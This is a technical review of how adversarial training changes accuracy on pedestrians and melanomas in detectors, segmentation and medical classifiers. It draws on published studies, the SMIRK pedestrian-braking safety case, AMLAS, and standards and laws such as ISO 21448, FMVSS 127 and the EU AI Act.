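A detector has to find each object as well as name it, so it outputs boxes, each with a class and a confidence. A box counts as correct if it has the right class and overlaps a true box enough. The usual measure of overlap is *intersection over union* (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and the usual minimum is 0.5. AP and mAP below are on a scale from 0 to 100.

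Chen, Kung and Chen (2021), in *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection*, trained SSD, a fast detector that locates and classifies objects in a single pass. They used a radius of 8/255 and two benchmarks of everyday photographs, PASCAL VOC with 20 classes and MS-COCO with 80. An attack on a detector's ordinary loss can put most of its effort into a few objects and leave the others almost untouched, because one object's loss can grow without limit. Chen and colleagues therefore capped the loss of each object. Their *object-wise* training adds up these capped losses, and their *class-wise* training first averages them within each class:

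$$L = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{j\in c}\ell_j$$

C is the number of classes in the image, n_c is the number of candidate boxes that match objects of class c, and ℓ_j is the capped loss for box j. Suppose an image shows one person and nine cars, each with the same number of matching boxes. The person then has half the weight in the class-wise average, but only a tenth in an average over all boxes.

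Object-wise and class-wise training both greatly reduced mAP on clean images. On PASCAL VOC, mAP fell from 75.2 to 51.8 with object-wise training and to 51.3 with class-wise training. On MS-COCO, it fell from 45.1 to 21.1 and 23.7, respectively. But class-wise training raised mAP on PASCAL VOC from 1.2 to 22.4 under a PGD attack on the classification loss. The drops on clean images look larger than the 8 to 13 points of accuracy that classifiers lost on CIFAR-10, although mAP and accuracy are different measures.

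One likely reason is that clean and attacked images push a detector's parameters in different directions during training. In *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector*, Dong, Wei and Lin (2022) trained an already adversarially trained SSD for a few more steps on attacked images and found that its loss rose on most clean images. Training on clean images also raised the loss on most attacked images, though by less.

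### Persons, cars and cows under attack

Chen and colleagues give AP for each PASCAL VOC class, but only under attack. These are some of the results for their strongest attack, which targets all the classes in an image evenly:

| Class | Object-wise training | Class-wise training |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 42.5 | 43.5 |
| Bicycle | 35.7 | 33.8 |
| Person | 31.1 | 31.6 |
| Horse | 27.7 | 28.4 |
| Chair | 10.9 | 10.9 |
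| Cat | 10.0 | 8.7 |
| Dog | 7.1 | 9.3 |
| Cow | 5.8 | 3.3 |
| Mean of all 20 classes | 20.3 | 19.9 |

The person class ranks fourth of 20 with either kind of training, well above the mean. An AP of 31 would still be far too low for a car that had to detect people during an adversarial attack.

Class frequency may partly explain this order. Persons are by far the most common class in PASCAL VOC, and in the Gaussian models with unequal class sizes, the common class does best. But frequency cannot be the only cause, because chairs are also common and have an AP of only 10.9, while horses are fairly rare and reach almost 28.

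Object size is another possible explanation. Chen and colleagues found that their attacks tended to fail on cars and bicycles, which they attributed to the large size at which these objects usually appear. But cats and dogs also often fill much of a PASCAL VOC photograph, and they are among the weakest classes. Similarity between classes, the leading explanation on CIFAR-10, better explains the results for cats, dogs and cows, but not for horses. A confusion matrix would help distinguish between these explanations, but Chen and colleagues do not provide one.

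Neither advantage necessarily applies to driving. Pedestrians are much rarer than cars in most recordings made from a vehicle, and a pedestrian 50 metres away covers few pixels. The good result for persons is therefore weak evidence about accuracy on the pedestrians a car most needs to detect early.

Class-wise training was also meant to make robustness more even across classes, but the evidence that it did is mixed. Under the attack in the table, the standard deviation of AP across the 20 classes, calculated from the full results, is about 10.8 with either kind of training. Under an older attack, which uses whichever of two perturbations raises the total loss more, class-wise training lowers it from about 11.5 to 10. Cows, the weakest class, do better with class-wise training under the older attack and worse under the stronger one. The kind of training makes almost no difference for persons.

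### Pedestrians before and after adversarial training

A direct comparison for pedestrians comes from LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and produces a three-dimensional cloud of points. An attacker can add, remove or shift points in this cloud. In *Enhancing 3D Robotic Vision Robustness by Minimizing Adversarial Mutual Information*, Darabi, Jayasuriya and colleagues (2024) trained detectors on KITTI, a benchmark recorded from a car. Their full method modifies adversarial training by introducing the attacked examples gradually and by penalising the *mutual information* between the perturbation and the detector's output, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. The last column of the table gives results under an attack that shifts points step by step to raise the loss.

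| Detector and training | Cars, clean | Cyclists, clean | Pedestrians, clean | Pedestrians, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars, ordinary | 77.31 | 62.78 | 52.33 | 30.59 |
| PointPillars, adversarial | 79.02 | 63.71 | 52.89 | 37.60 |
| PointPillars, full method | 78.78 | 63.65 | 52.73 | 51.37 |
| TED, ordinary | 87.91 | 75.83 | 67.86 | 55.83 |
| TED, adversarial | 88.00 | 75.81 | 67.53 | 57.02 |
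| TED, full method | 88.29 | 75.74 | 67.02 | 66.27 |

Pedestrians are the weakest class from the start, but their clean AP always changes by less than a point. With the full method, TED gains 0.4 points on cars and loses 0.8 on pedestrians. A safety engineer would worry about this pattern, but the table doesn't report variation between training runs, and a difference this small could easily be chance.

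The clean AP may have held up partly because adversarial training alone had little effect, raising AP for attacked pedestrians by 7 points in one detector and by about 1 in the other. The full method looks far better, since pedestrians keep nearly all their AP under attack and lose almost none on clean data, but results this good need a stronger test. The detection experiments use four general kinds of attack, none designed to defeat the full method, and they omit PGD, which Darabi and colleagues did use against classifiers of single objects. The measurements cover a critical class, but it is uncertain whether they apply to cameras or to training that withstands stronger attacks.

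The comparison is incomplete for camera images from the same benchmark. Choi and Tian (2022), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, trained the YOLOv4 detector on KITTI and on the traffic-related classes of MS-COCO. They report clean mAP after ordinary training (80.1 on KITTI and 66.1 on MS-COCO), but only mAP under attack after adversarial training. They never report a separate AP for pedestrians. Testing the finished models on the clean test images would have supplied both missing figures.

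Choi and Tian's results do point to an error that classifiers cannot make, which is missing an object entirely. YOLOv4 gives each box an *objectness* score, its confidence that the box contains any object. With a radius of 4/255 on KITTI, a PGD attack on the classification loss lowered mAP by 2.6 points, an attack on the location loss lowered it by 4.1, and an attack on objectness lowered it by 51.7. A detector that gives a pedestrian a low objectness score treats that part of the image as empty, which is usually worse than confusing a pedestrian with a cyclist. However, the examples that Choi and Tian show mostly have the opposite error, boxes where there is no object. Training against objectness attacks raised mAP under such an attack from 28.4 to 49.4, while training against classification attacks raised it only to 39.3. A list of likely confusions between classes, like those that CIFAR-10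 experiments suggest, would not include missed objects.

Some applications have too little data for adversarial training to work. In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned detectors to find cars in aerial video, using 780 training images from the site. They tried adversarial training but left it out of their comparison because it was highly unstable and gave bad results in every setting. Their method blacks out the background in some training images and puts random patches on the cars. With their method, the detector's average confidence in the true cars was 0.92 on clean images, compared with 0.96 after ordinary fine-tuning. Under an attack tailored to each defence, it was 0.62 with their method and 0.14 after ordinary fine-tuning.

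One variant that Wang and colleagues tested shows that average confidence is a poor substitute for recall and precision. When training ended on images with blacked-out backgrounds, the detector's average confidence on clean images was still 0.81, but its AP had dropped to 64 because it reported many cars that were not there. Adding a final phase of training that included the original images fixed this.

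### Street scenes labelled pixel by pixel

*Semantic segmentation* assigns a class to every pixel, so a car can use it to separate road from pavement and people from buildings. Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, tested such models on PASCAL VOC and on Cityscapes, a benchmark of urban street scenes. For a class in segmentation, IoU is the number of pixels that the model correctly assigns to the class, divided by the number that belong to the class or that the model assigns to it. The mean over classes gives each class equal weight, whereas pixel accuracy weights each class by its area. The figures below are for clean images and the DeepLabv3 network, with adversarial training on attacked images only:

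| Dataset and measure | Ordinary | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, pixel accuracy | 93.1% | 84.7% |
| Cityscapes, mean IoU over classes | 67.0% | 34.8% |
| PASCAL VOC, pixel accuracy | 91.8% | 80.1% |
| PASCAL VOC, pixel accuracy on objects only | 87.8% | 39.8% |
| PASCAL VOC, mean IoU over classes | 68.8% | 24.7% |

On Cityscapes, adversarial training lowers pixel accuracy by 8 points and almost halves mean IoU. Pixel accuracy depends largely on roads, buildings and vegetation, which cover most of the pixels, so the heavier losses must be on classes that cover less of the image. As a rough estimate, if the five largest of the 19 classes still had an IoU of 80% after adversarial training, the other 14 would average about 19%. Persons are among the small classes, but Halmosi and colleagues do not list results for each class, so the loss for persons could be larger or smaller than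 this estimate suggests.

The PASCAL VOC results allow a more exact calculation. Background makes up 74% of the pixels, and from the identity connecting overall and class-wise accuracy, background accuracy is about 93% before adversarial training and 94% after. The whole loss therefore falls on the objects, where accuracy drops by 48 points, compared with 12 points overall.

A different training method avoids nearly all of this loss. Halmosi and colleagues also tested models by Croce and colleagues, who started from a network already adversarially trained on ImageNet. The larger of these models has a mean IoU of 73.5% on clean PASCAL VOC images, compared with 75.4% for its normally trained counterpart. Accuracy on objects alone falls by 1.6 points, from 90.1% to 88.5%.

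Under attack, however, these models segment large objects more accurately than small ones. Halmosi and colleagues combined ten attacks and computed mean IoU in two ways. When they pooled the pixels of all images before computing the IoU of each class, the smaller model scored 32.8%. When they computed IoU image by image and then averaged, which gives small objects more influence, it scored 13.2%. In one of their examples, the attacks completely remove several small birds from the model's output but leave a large bird mostly intact. Distant pedestrians also appear small, so a security case for pedestrian detection would need results by size.

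Other models kept most of their clean accuracy without becoming robust. Several published methods train on half clean and half attacked images. On Cityscapes, a model trained with one of these methods has a mean IoU of 64.0% on clean images, 3 points below ordinary training, but 0.04% under the ten attacks. A small loss of clean accuracy may therefore mean only that training did not make the model robust, so an engineer should read clean and robust results together.

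### Detectors with smaller clean losses

If clean and attacked images compete for the same parameters, separate parameters should reduce the conflict. Dong and colleagues built a detector, RobustDet, that estimates how an image has been perturbed and then mixes several sets of convolution filters accordingly. On clean PASCAL VOC images, its mAP is 75.4, against 77.5 for the standard SSD and 46.7 to 51.9 for the earlier robust versions they compared it with. It is also more robust than those versions, with a mAP of 41.5 under an attack on the classification loss. On clean MS-COCO images, the drop from the standard SSD is larger, from 42.0 to 36.7.

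Dong and colleagues report only averages, and a small average loss is compatible with a large loss in one class. With 20 classes, a drop of 2.1 points in mAP means a total loss of 42 points of AP, all of which could in principle come from the person class. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the published figures do not rule it out.

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning*, used a related method to improve accuracy on clean images. They fine-tuned EfficientDet detectors on clean and attacked images together, but kept separate *batch normalisation* statistics for each, which are the means and variances a network uses to rescale its internal signals. After training, they discarded the statistics for attacked images. The method raised clean mAP on MS-COCO by 0.3 to 1.1 points and made detectors more accurate on images with natural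 distortions such as blur. Its main purpose is better accuracy in ordinary use, so the result does not show that detectors can gain strong protection against attackers without losing clean accuracy.

This improvement did not always extend to small objects. In two of the six detector sizes, AP for small objects fell while overall mAP rose. In EfficientDet-D4, for instance, AP for small objects fell from 33.0 to 32.4 while mAP rose from 49.3 to 49.8. In the other four sizes, AP for small objects rose by up to 1.9 points. Accuracy on small objects therefore does not consistently fall, but a team would still have to check the detector it planned to use.

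None of these methods makes training pay more attention to pedestrians because of the harm that a miss could do. A *safety-weighted loss* does this by multiplying the loss for each object by a weight:

$$L = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The weight w_i could depend on how soon the car might reach the person. Suppose one pedestrian is stepping into the car's lane 15 metres ahead and another is on the pavement 60 metres away. An ordinary loss and the class-wise average above both penalise the detector equally for missing either pedestrian, although the class-wise average may give pedestrians as a class a larger share. With weights of 5 and 1, missing the pedestrian in the lane counts five times as much as missing the one on the pavement.

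As with a cost matrix, the engineer can set a weight too low. For example, at motorway speed, a pedestrian 60 metres away may already be too close for the car to stop. The weights would also have to be in both the loss used to generate the attack and the loss that the detector minimises. Otherwise, training might do little to make the detector more robust on the pedestrians who matter most. None of the detector studies above tested such weights together with adversarial training.

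### Skin lesions, chest X-rays and tissue slides

Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, trained ResNets with 8 to 50 layers on three medical tasks. They classified skin lesions as melanoma or not, chest X-rays as pneumonia or normal, and retinal scans as one of three diseases or normal. The training radius was 1/255 for skin lesions, 3/255 for X-rays and 10/255 for retinal scans. These are the accuracies on clean images:

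| Images and training | 8 layers | 20 layers | 32 layers | 50 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, ordinary | 95.53% | 95.03% | 95.07% | 95.20% |
| Skin lesions, adversarial | 88.14% | 89.56% | 88.02% | 89.64% |
| Chest X-rays, ordinary | 97.43% | 97.46% | 97.41% | 96.90% |
| Chest X-rays, adversarial | 94.01% | 88.27% | 84.92% | 89.90% |
| Retinal scans, ordinary | 95.53% | 95.03% | 95.07% | 95.20% |
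| Retinal scans, adversarial | 78.12% | 71.01% | 62.77% | 88.67% |

All 12 models lost accuracy. However, the ordinary results for skin lesions and retinal scans match to two decimal places in all four networks, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. One of the two rows is probably a copying error, so the size of the loss is uncertain for at least one of these tasks.

The skin-lesion accuracies in the table may also be higher than either kind of training would achieve on new patients. The images come from HAM10000, a public collection of about 10,000, but Rodriguez and colleagues describe a set of 17,800, which must therefore include repeated or altered copies. They split the set at random, so copies of the same image could end up in both the training and the test data.

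Rodriguez and colleagues do not report sensitivity, so we cannot tell from the accuracies how many melanomas the networks missed. Accuracy is the average of sensitivity and *specificity*, the share of other lesions that the network classifies correctly, weighted by each class's share of the test set. With 50 layers, accuracy fell by 5.6 points. If the test set had equal numbers of both kinds, that fall could come from a loss of 11 points in sensitivity alone, or from the same loss in specificity alone, with no more missed melanomas than before. If melanomas made up only 10% of the test set, the same fall in accuracy could include a loss of up to 56 points in sensitivity.

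Losses were smaller on microscope slides of tumours. Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (*Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, 2022) trained networks to tell apart three subtypes of kidney cancer and two of stomach cancer, and tested them on patients from other hospitals. They measured performance by the *area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (AUROC), which is 1 for a perfect ranking of patients and 0.5 for guessing. Adversarial training lowered the AUROC of a ResNet from 0.960 to 0.954 for kidney cancer and from 0.782 to 0.754 for stomach cancer. It lowered the kidney cancer AUROC of a vision transformer, a newer type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, from 0.958 to 0.938.

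Adversarial training gave useful protection despite these small losses. Under the strongest of three main PGD attacks, the kidney AUROC of the ResNet was 0.429 after ordinary training and 0.932 after adversarial training. But that attack had a radius of only 0.0015, or about 0.4/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, which is roughly a twentieth of the usual radius on CIFAR-10. The networks therefore had to withstand much smaller perturbations, and the results do not show that medical images would avoid the larger losses seen elsewhere.

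### How AUROC can hide missed cancers

An AUROC that hardly changes does not mean that a network finds as many cancers as before. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen malignant image receives a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. Sensitivity depends on a threshold t, above which the clinic treats an image as suspicious:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(S^{+} > S^{-}), \qquad \text{sensitivity} = \Pr(S^{+} > t)$$

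Here S⁺ and S⁻ are the scores of a malignant and a benign image. If training lowers every score by the same amount, each malignant image still ranks above the same benign ones, so AUROC stays the same. But fewer malignant images exceed the old threshold.

Suppose benign and malignant scores follow bell curves with means of 0 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 1. The second column of the table describes a network whose scores are all 0.5 lower. In the third column, the malignant scores have a mean of 3.16 and a standard deviation of 2.

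| | Original network | All scores lower | Malignant scores more spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.921 | 0.921 | 0.921 |
| Sensitivity at the old threshold | 84.1% | 69.1% | 86.0% |
| Sensitivity when specificity is 50% | 97.7% | 97.7% | 94.3% |

When all scores are lower, the number of missed cancers per thousand almost doubles, from 159 to 309. The clinic can undo this completely by lowering the threshold to 0.5, so developers should choose the threshold again after adversarial training, on images not used in the final test.

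A new threshold does not solve the problem in the third column. In that column, the network does slightly better at the old threshold but worse at the low thresholds screening programmes use to miss as few cancers as possible. At a specificity of 50%, it misses 57 cancers per thousand instead of 23. Some malignant images have become easier to recognise and others harder, and AUROC averages the two changes.

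Detectors also depend on a confidence threshold for reporting boxes, and robust training can shift their confidence considerably. In tests by Dong and colleagues, an earlier adversarially trained detector typically gave its boxes on clean images a confidence of around 0.7, compared with about 0.95 for RobustDet. Average precision (AP) does not depend on a single confidence threshold, so it can stay fairly steady while recall at a fixed threshold changes. For a braking system, the relevant figure is recall at the threshold in use.

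### Dangerous subtypes within a class

Even sensitivity for melanoma is an average over different kinds of melanoma. Some contain little or no dark pigment, for example, and are easy to mistake for harmless lesions. *Hidden stratification* is the name for the problem that arises when a class contains subtypes without labels of their own and a model does badly on one of them. AUROC for the whole class is exactly a weighted average over the subtypes,

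$$\text{AUROC} = \sum_k q_k\,\text{AUROC}_k$$

where q_k is the share of malignant images that belong to subtype k, and the benign images are the same throughout. Suppose 90% of melanomas are typical, with an AUROC of 0.96, and 10% are of a rarer subtype with 0.90. The overall figure is 0.954. If adversarial training raised the first to 0.97 and lowered the second to 0.81, the overall figure would still be 0.954.

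Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) documented the problem in ordinarily trained models, in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. One of their examples is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. Many of the patients already had a chest drain, a tube doctors insert to treat the condition. AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The model did worse on untreated patients, who would benefit most from a quick diagnosis.

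The studies described here do not establish whether adversarial training makes such failures worse. The mathematical models give some reason to expect that it does, because a rare subtype that resembles benign lesions has two properties that can make a class lose accuracy. But training that discourages reliance on fragile features might also discourage some shortcuts. A chest drain, however, is large and clearly visible, so a robust model could use it as easily as an ordinary model could.

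The same kind of averaging affects the pathology results. For attacked slides, Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues report a *micro-averaged* AUROC, which pools the decisions about all three kidney cancer subtypes. Clear cell carcinoma is by far the most common of the three, so it influences the pooled figure most, and a loss confined to the rarest subtype would barely change that figure.

### Measured losses and losses inferred from CIFAR-10

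Of the studies above, only the LiDAR experiments by Darabi and colleagues compare clean results for a critical class before and after adversarial training, and those results barely changed. The segmentation results show a large loss on objects as a group but do not report persons separately. The melanoma results show a loss of accuracy, which may or may not include a loss of sensitivity.

Anyone who expects pedestrians or melanomas to lose more accuracy than other classes is therefore inferring this mainly from benchmarks such as CIFAR-10, where the error rate for cats roughly tripled. The inference is reasonable as a warning because the suspected causes also exist in road scenes and medical images. Melanomas resemble harmless moles, and distant pedestrians can resemble posts or parts of the background. The inference is much weaker as a prediction of how large the difference will be, or even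 of whether these classes will lose more than others. Persons did better than most classes in the tests by Chen, Kung and Chen, and a detector can miss an object in ways that no ten-class photograph benchmark can reproduce. The loss also depends on the radius used in training. A network trained to resist changes of 0.4/255 loses much less accuracy than one trained at 8/255.

In a safety case, the CIFAR-10 results are a reason to look for a loss in the critical class, but they cannot be used to estimate its size. Measuring the loss usually requires no new training. A team that has kept the detector's standard and adversarially trained versions can run both on the same clean images and count the pedestrians each detects at the threshold in use, counting near and distant pedestrians separately.

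## What safety guidance and published safety cases require

A team might not measure the recall of a critical class before and after adversarial training unless a standard, regulator or assessor requires it. If an overall accuracy figure is enough, the team can comply without measuring recall for pedestrians separately. Current guidance for road vehicles and medical devices mostly requires more than an overall figure. It usually refers to hazards, driving scenarios or patient groups, but rarely sets a minimum accuracy for each class.

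### From a hazard to a requirement on the model

AMLAS, the University of York's method for building a safety case for a machine-learning component, describes in detail how to derive a test from a hazard. Safety engineers first trace how the component's errors could contribute to the hazard. They then write a requirement for the component in ordinary language, such as finding pedestrians near a crossing. The requirement can be less strict if another sensor would catch some of the component's errors.

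The next stage turns this requirement into quantities that developers can measure. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, the component must detect any person in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93, whatever the person's pose and across the lighting conditions the system will meet. Developers train candidate models and choose one. Testers sufficiently independent of the developers then check it on images the developers have never seen.

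The key rule for class-wise accuracy is that requirements must concern the outputs that the safety analysis identified as safety-related, "not just generic performance measures". A model's average accuracy over ten object classes would therefore not support a claim about pedestrians. Even an accuracy of 0.93 for "any person" is an average over near and distant people, adults and children.

AMLAS mentions a minimum performance for each class only in an example, and its examples are not binding. In that example, five candidate models all exceed the minimum for each of ten classes, but each does better on a particular class. The developers have to decide which class matters most, and the answer may differ between town and countryside. A team choosing between adversarially trained models would face the same decision.

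Another example is a system that sorts patients with retinal disease by urgency. A curve of hits against false alarms shows how many urgent cases the model finds at each threshold, but not how it classifies the ones it misses. The confusion matrix shows that the model labelled urgent cases as routine 13 times, and that one human specialist did so 20 times.

AMLAS uses "robustness" more broadly than papers on adversarial training do, to mean performing well on inputs that differ somewhat from the training data, for instance because a road is flooded or a sensor has failed. Hawkins and colleagues accept mathematical proofs that small pixel changes cannot alter an answer, but warn that a proof for changes of up to 0.06 per pixel is little help in predicting how the model will behave in rain. High robust accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model meets an AMLAS robustness requirement unless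 someone can relate the perturbation radius to a real condition.

AMLAS also allows the rest of the system to compensate for model errors. In one example, a pedestrian detector with a required accuracy of 80% is run on several consecutive video frames, and the system accepts the majority answer. If errors in different frames were independent, a majority of five would be right 94% of the time. But a pedestrian who is hard to see in one frame is usually hard to see in the next. If adversarial training makes a detector consistently miss one kind of pedestrian, voting across frames will help little.

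### SMIRK, a safety case for pedestrian braking

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published what they believe is the first complete application of AMLAS by anyone other than its developers. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. It covers a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic, at most one pedestrian and a top speed of 70 km/h.

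A radar detects objects that the car would hit within 4 seconds. When it finds one, a YOLOv5 detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If the detector reports a pedestrian, a second network checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data and can block braking if it doesn't. This *anomaly check* is meant to stop the car from braking for objects that the detector has mistaken for people.

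Borg and colleagues identified two hazards. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, the consequences may be fatal, but the driver can still brake. If it brakes for nothing, which they call *ghost braking*, the consequences may also be fatal, and the driver has no chance to counteract it. They turned these hazards into numerical requirements for the pedestrian recognition component:

- Within 80 metres, it must identify pedestrians with an accuracy of 93%.
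- Within 50 metres, it must miss no more than 7% of pedestrians.
- Within 80 metres, it must make no more than one false detection per 1,000 images.
- In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, it must not miss a pedestrian within 80 metres more than once.
- It must place pedestrians within 50 centimetres of their true position and process at least 10 images a second.

The 80-metre range fits the hazard, since a car at 70 km/h travels 78 metres in 4 seconds. The 93% figure has a weaker basis, since Borg and colleagues took it from the AMLAS example and then confirmed by experiment that it was workable for SMIRK. AMLAS, though, recommends deriving acceptable risk from existing systems, safety standards or the judgement of experts and users.

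Besides the whole test set, Borg and colleagues tested eight slices: near, distant, running, walking and partly hidden pedestrians, and men, women and children. They chose the slices because of known limits of the technology or for fairness. Only the near-pedestrian slice has its own numerical limit, the 7% for misses within 50 metres. The closest equivalents for the other slices are the robustness requirements, under which SMIRK must identify pedestrians whatever their pose, size and appearance, but these don't specify how much the results may differ.

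Borg and colleagues' safety case does not consider attacks because ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard they followed, excludes them. They gave security a low priority in the design for the same reason. They planned to study adversarial attacks later and recommended that engineers consider safety and security together.

### A limit met on average but not for a road worker

The independent testers concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements. The results by slice are less reassuring. This table shows how many pedestrians SMIRK missed in the final test images at all distances:

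| Slice | Images | Missed without anomaly check | Missed with anomaly check | Recall with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 67,609 | 54 | 2,600 | 96.2% |
| Women | 67,569 | 74 | 87 | 99.9% |
| Children | 67,534 | 4,126 | 4,329 | 93.6% |
| Partly hidden | 1,031 | 165 | 226 | 78.1% |

Children have the most misses, but nearly all of these are more than 80 metres away, outside the required range. The anomaly check adds 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of these involve men.

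The "men" in these images are all the same simulated construction worker. The anomaly check learned what pedestrians look like from two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, so it probably vetoed the worker because of his work clothes. An engineer who read only the slice's label might instead look for a difference between men and women.

SMIRK misses the construction worker more often than the limit for missed pedestrians allows. Borg and colleagues do not report how many of his images are within 50 metres, but all three figures in the test went through the same scenarios, so he should account for about a third of the 87,012 pedestrian images at that range, or 29,000. On that estimate, SMIRK misses him about 9% of the time within 50 metres, above the limit of 7%. The published rate for all pedestrians is 3.2%. Borg and colleagues did compare one type of pedestrian with the numerical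 limits, but they chose children, whose miss rate at that range was only 0.8%.

A single veto can matter a great deal because SMIRK keeps rejecting any object it has rejected once. Still, in 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, it started braking at the first opportunity every time and avoided a collision in all but two, where the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. The construction worker appeared in just four of the 25 encounters, so these tests could easily have missed the problem.

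Even without the anomaly check, a low average miss rate can hide a much higher one for a particular group, such as partly hidden pedestrians. Borg and colleagues define these as pedestrians touching the edge of the image, as people do when they enter or leave the camera's view. SMIRK missed 165 of them, or 16%. It also missed 165 pedestrians in total within 50 metres, and these are almost certainly the same images, because pedestrians at the edge of the image have to be close to the car. The published miss rate within 50 metres was still only 0.18%, because partly hidden pedestrians make up only about 1% of the pedestrian images at that range.

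Borg and colleagues also give two different limits for the share of image sequences in which SMIRK may fail, 1% in the written requirement and 3% in their results tables. With the anomaly check, SMIRK failed in 2.3% of sequences, which meets only the limit in the tables. Without the check, it failed in 0.13%.

SMIRK's anomaly check reduced false detections within 80 metres from 2.1 to 0.15 per 1,000 images, which brought the system within its limit, but it also caused many more misses for one kind of pedestrian. An engineer should look for a similar side effect after adversarial training. Borg and colleagues did not use adversarial training, so their results cannot show how it affects pedestrians.

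### Scenarios, subgroups and classes in standards and law

Three voluntary documents cover the safety of vehicles like those in the examples above. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate, for instance because the system cannot recognise a person in unusual clothes. ISO/PAS 8800 extends the ISO standards for road vehicles to components that use AI. UL 4600 covers the safety cases of autonomous products, including driverless cars. US law also regulates emergency braking, through FMVSS 127. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes guidance for medical devices, and the EU's AI Act applies to many kinds of high-risk systems.

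| Text | Publication and deadlines | What the evidence has to cover |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Standard since 2022 | Hazardous scenarios |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Provisional specification since December 2024 | Safety requirements derived from vehicle hazards |
| UL 4600 | Third edition, 2023 | The claims in the developer's safety case |
| FMVSS 127 | Adopted May 2024; compliance due September 2029, with a proposed delay to September 2031 | Each test scenario |
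| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Draft published January 2025 | Overall results and relevant subgroups |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | In force since 2024; high-risk duties apply from December 2027 or August 2028 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of the system |

ISO 21448 requires developers to show that no unreasonable risk remains from the system's design limits. According to Borg and colleagues, developers test the system in scenarios they know to be hazardous, then look for hazardous scenarios they had not thought of. Average accuracy cannot replace this work because it does not show how the car behaves in any particular scenario. However, the standard does not set a minimum recall for pedestrians or any other class.

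ISO/PAS 8800 is closer to AMLAS. Developers derive safety requirements for the AI component from those for the vehicle, then use evidence to argue that the component meets them. They have to consider pedestrians separately if missing one could contribute to a hazard, but they choose the measure and the limit. UL 4600 also leaves those choices to the developer. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote argument templates for autonomous systems that use machine learning, cite UL 4600 as a standard that sets high-level objectives without prescribing how to show that a product meets them. If a developer relied on average accuracy, it would be up to the assessor to object.

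FMVSS 127 is more concrete. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, adopted it to require emergency braking for vehicles and pedestrians on new cars and light trucks. A car must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness and brake automatically for them at speeds up to 45 mph, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026). AftermarketNews' *NHTSA Issues New Standard for Automatic Emergency Braking* gives the minimum speed as 6.2 mph. In one test, a pedestrian crosses from behind an obstruction. An amendment, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (Federal Register, 2024), corrected an error in that scenario.

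Because the car has to avoid a collision in each scenario, good results in daylight cannot make up for a failure in the dark. In preliminary government tests of 2025 models, current systems had difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light, according to NHTSA's press release *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* (24 November 2026). Despite the release's title, the two-year delay is still a proposal, open for comment for 60 days after its formal publication. Harris and colleagues reported in April 2026 that an industry lawsuit against the rule was on hold.

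A limited set of test scenarios may miss an accuracy loss that affects only some pedestrians. SMIRK braked in all four of its encounters with the construction worker, though it missed him in about 9% of nearby images. FMVSS 127 tests whether the whole car avoids a collision, which is closer to the harm than a detector's recall, but it does not measure recall across the variety of people on a real road.

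The FDA's 2025 draft guidance for medical devices recommends that developers report performance both overall and for relevant subgroups, such as patients grouped by age, sex or race. These results could show that a melanoma classifier works less well for older patients, but they would show a loss on a rare kind of melanoma only if the developer also treated that kind as a subgroup. The recommendations are not binding, and they do not set a minimum sensitivity for every disease.

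Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. In the instructions for use, developers must state the system's accuracy and how they measured it. The article doesn't require separate figures for each class, so a single overall figure could satisfy that duty. Elsewhere, the Act requires the technical documentation to include accuracy for the specific persons or groups on whom the system is meant to be used. That could cover older patients, but it does not clearly cover a class such as a type of lesion.

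The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act and has been in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties. According to a July 2026 article in *The National Law Review*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as some systems for hiring or education, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies Article 15 directly to many medical devices but not to cars, which remain under separate EU vehicle law.

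### Retraining for security

Guidance that requires good evidence by scenario or subgroup gives little protection if a team can later retrain the model and keep the old results. In AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues require developers to repeat the deployment process for every update to the component, whatever the reason, including testing it in the system against the safety requirements. The claim that a model meets its safety requirements also applies only to the model the team tested, so it does not cover an adversarially trained version.

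AMLAS treats security requirements as safety requirements only if they affect the safety of the model's output, but it lists adversarial behaviour among the causes of erroneous inputs that the system must tolerate. A team that follows AMLAS could therefore have a safety reason to introduce adversarial training, and would then have to check how the training affected recall.

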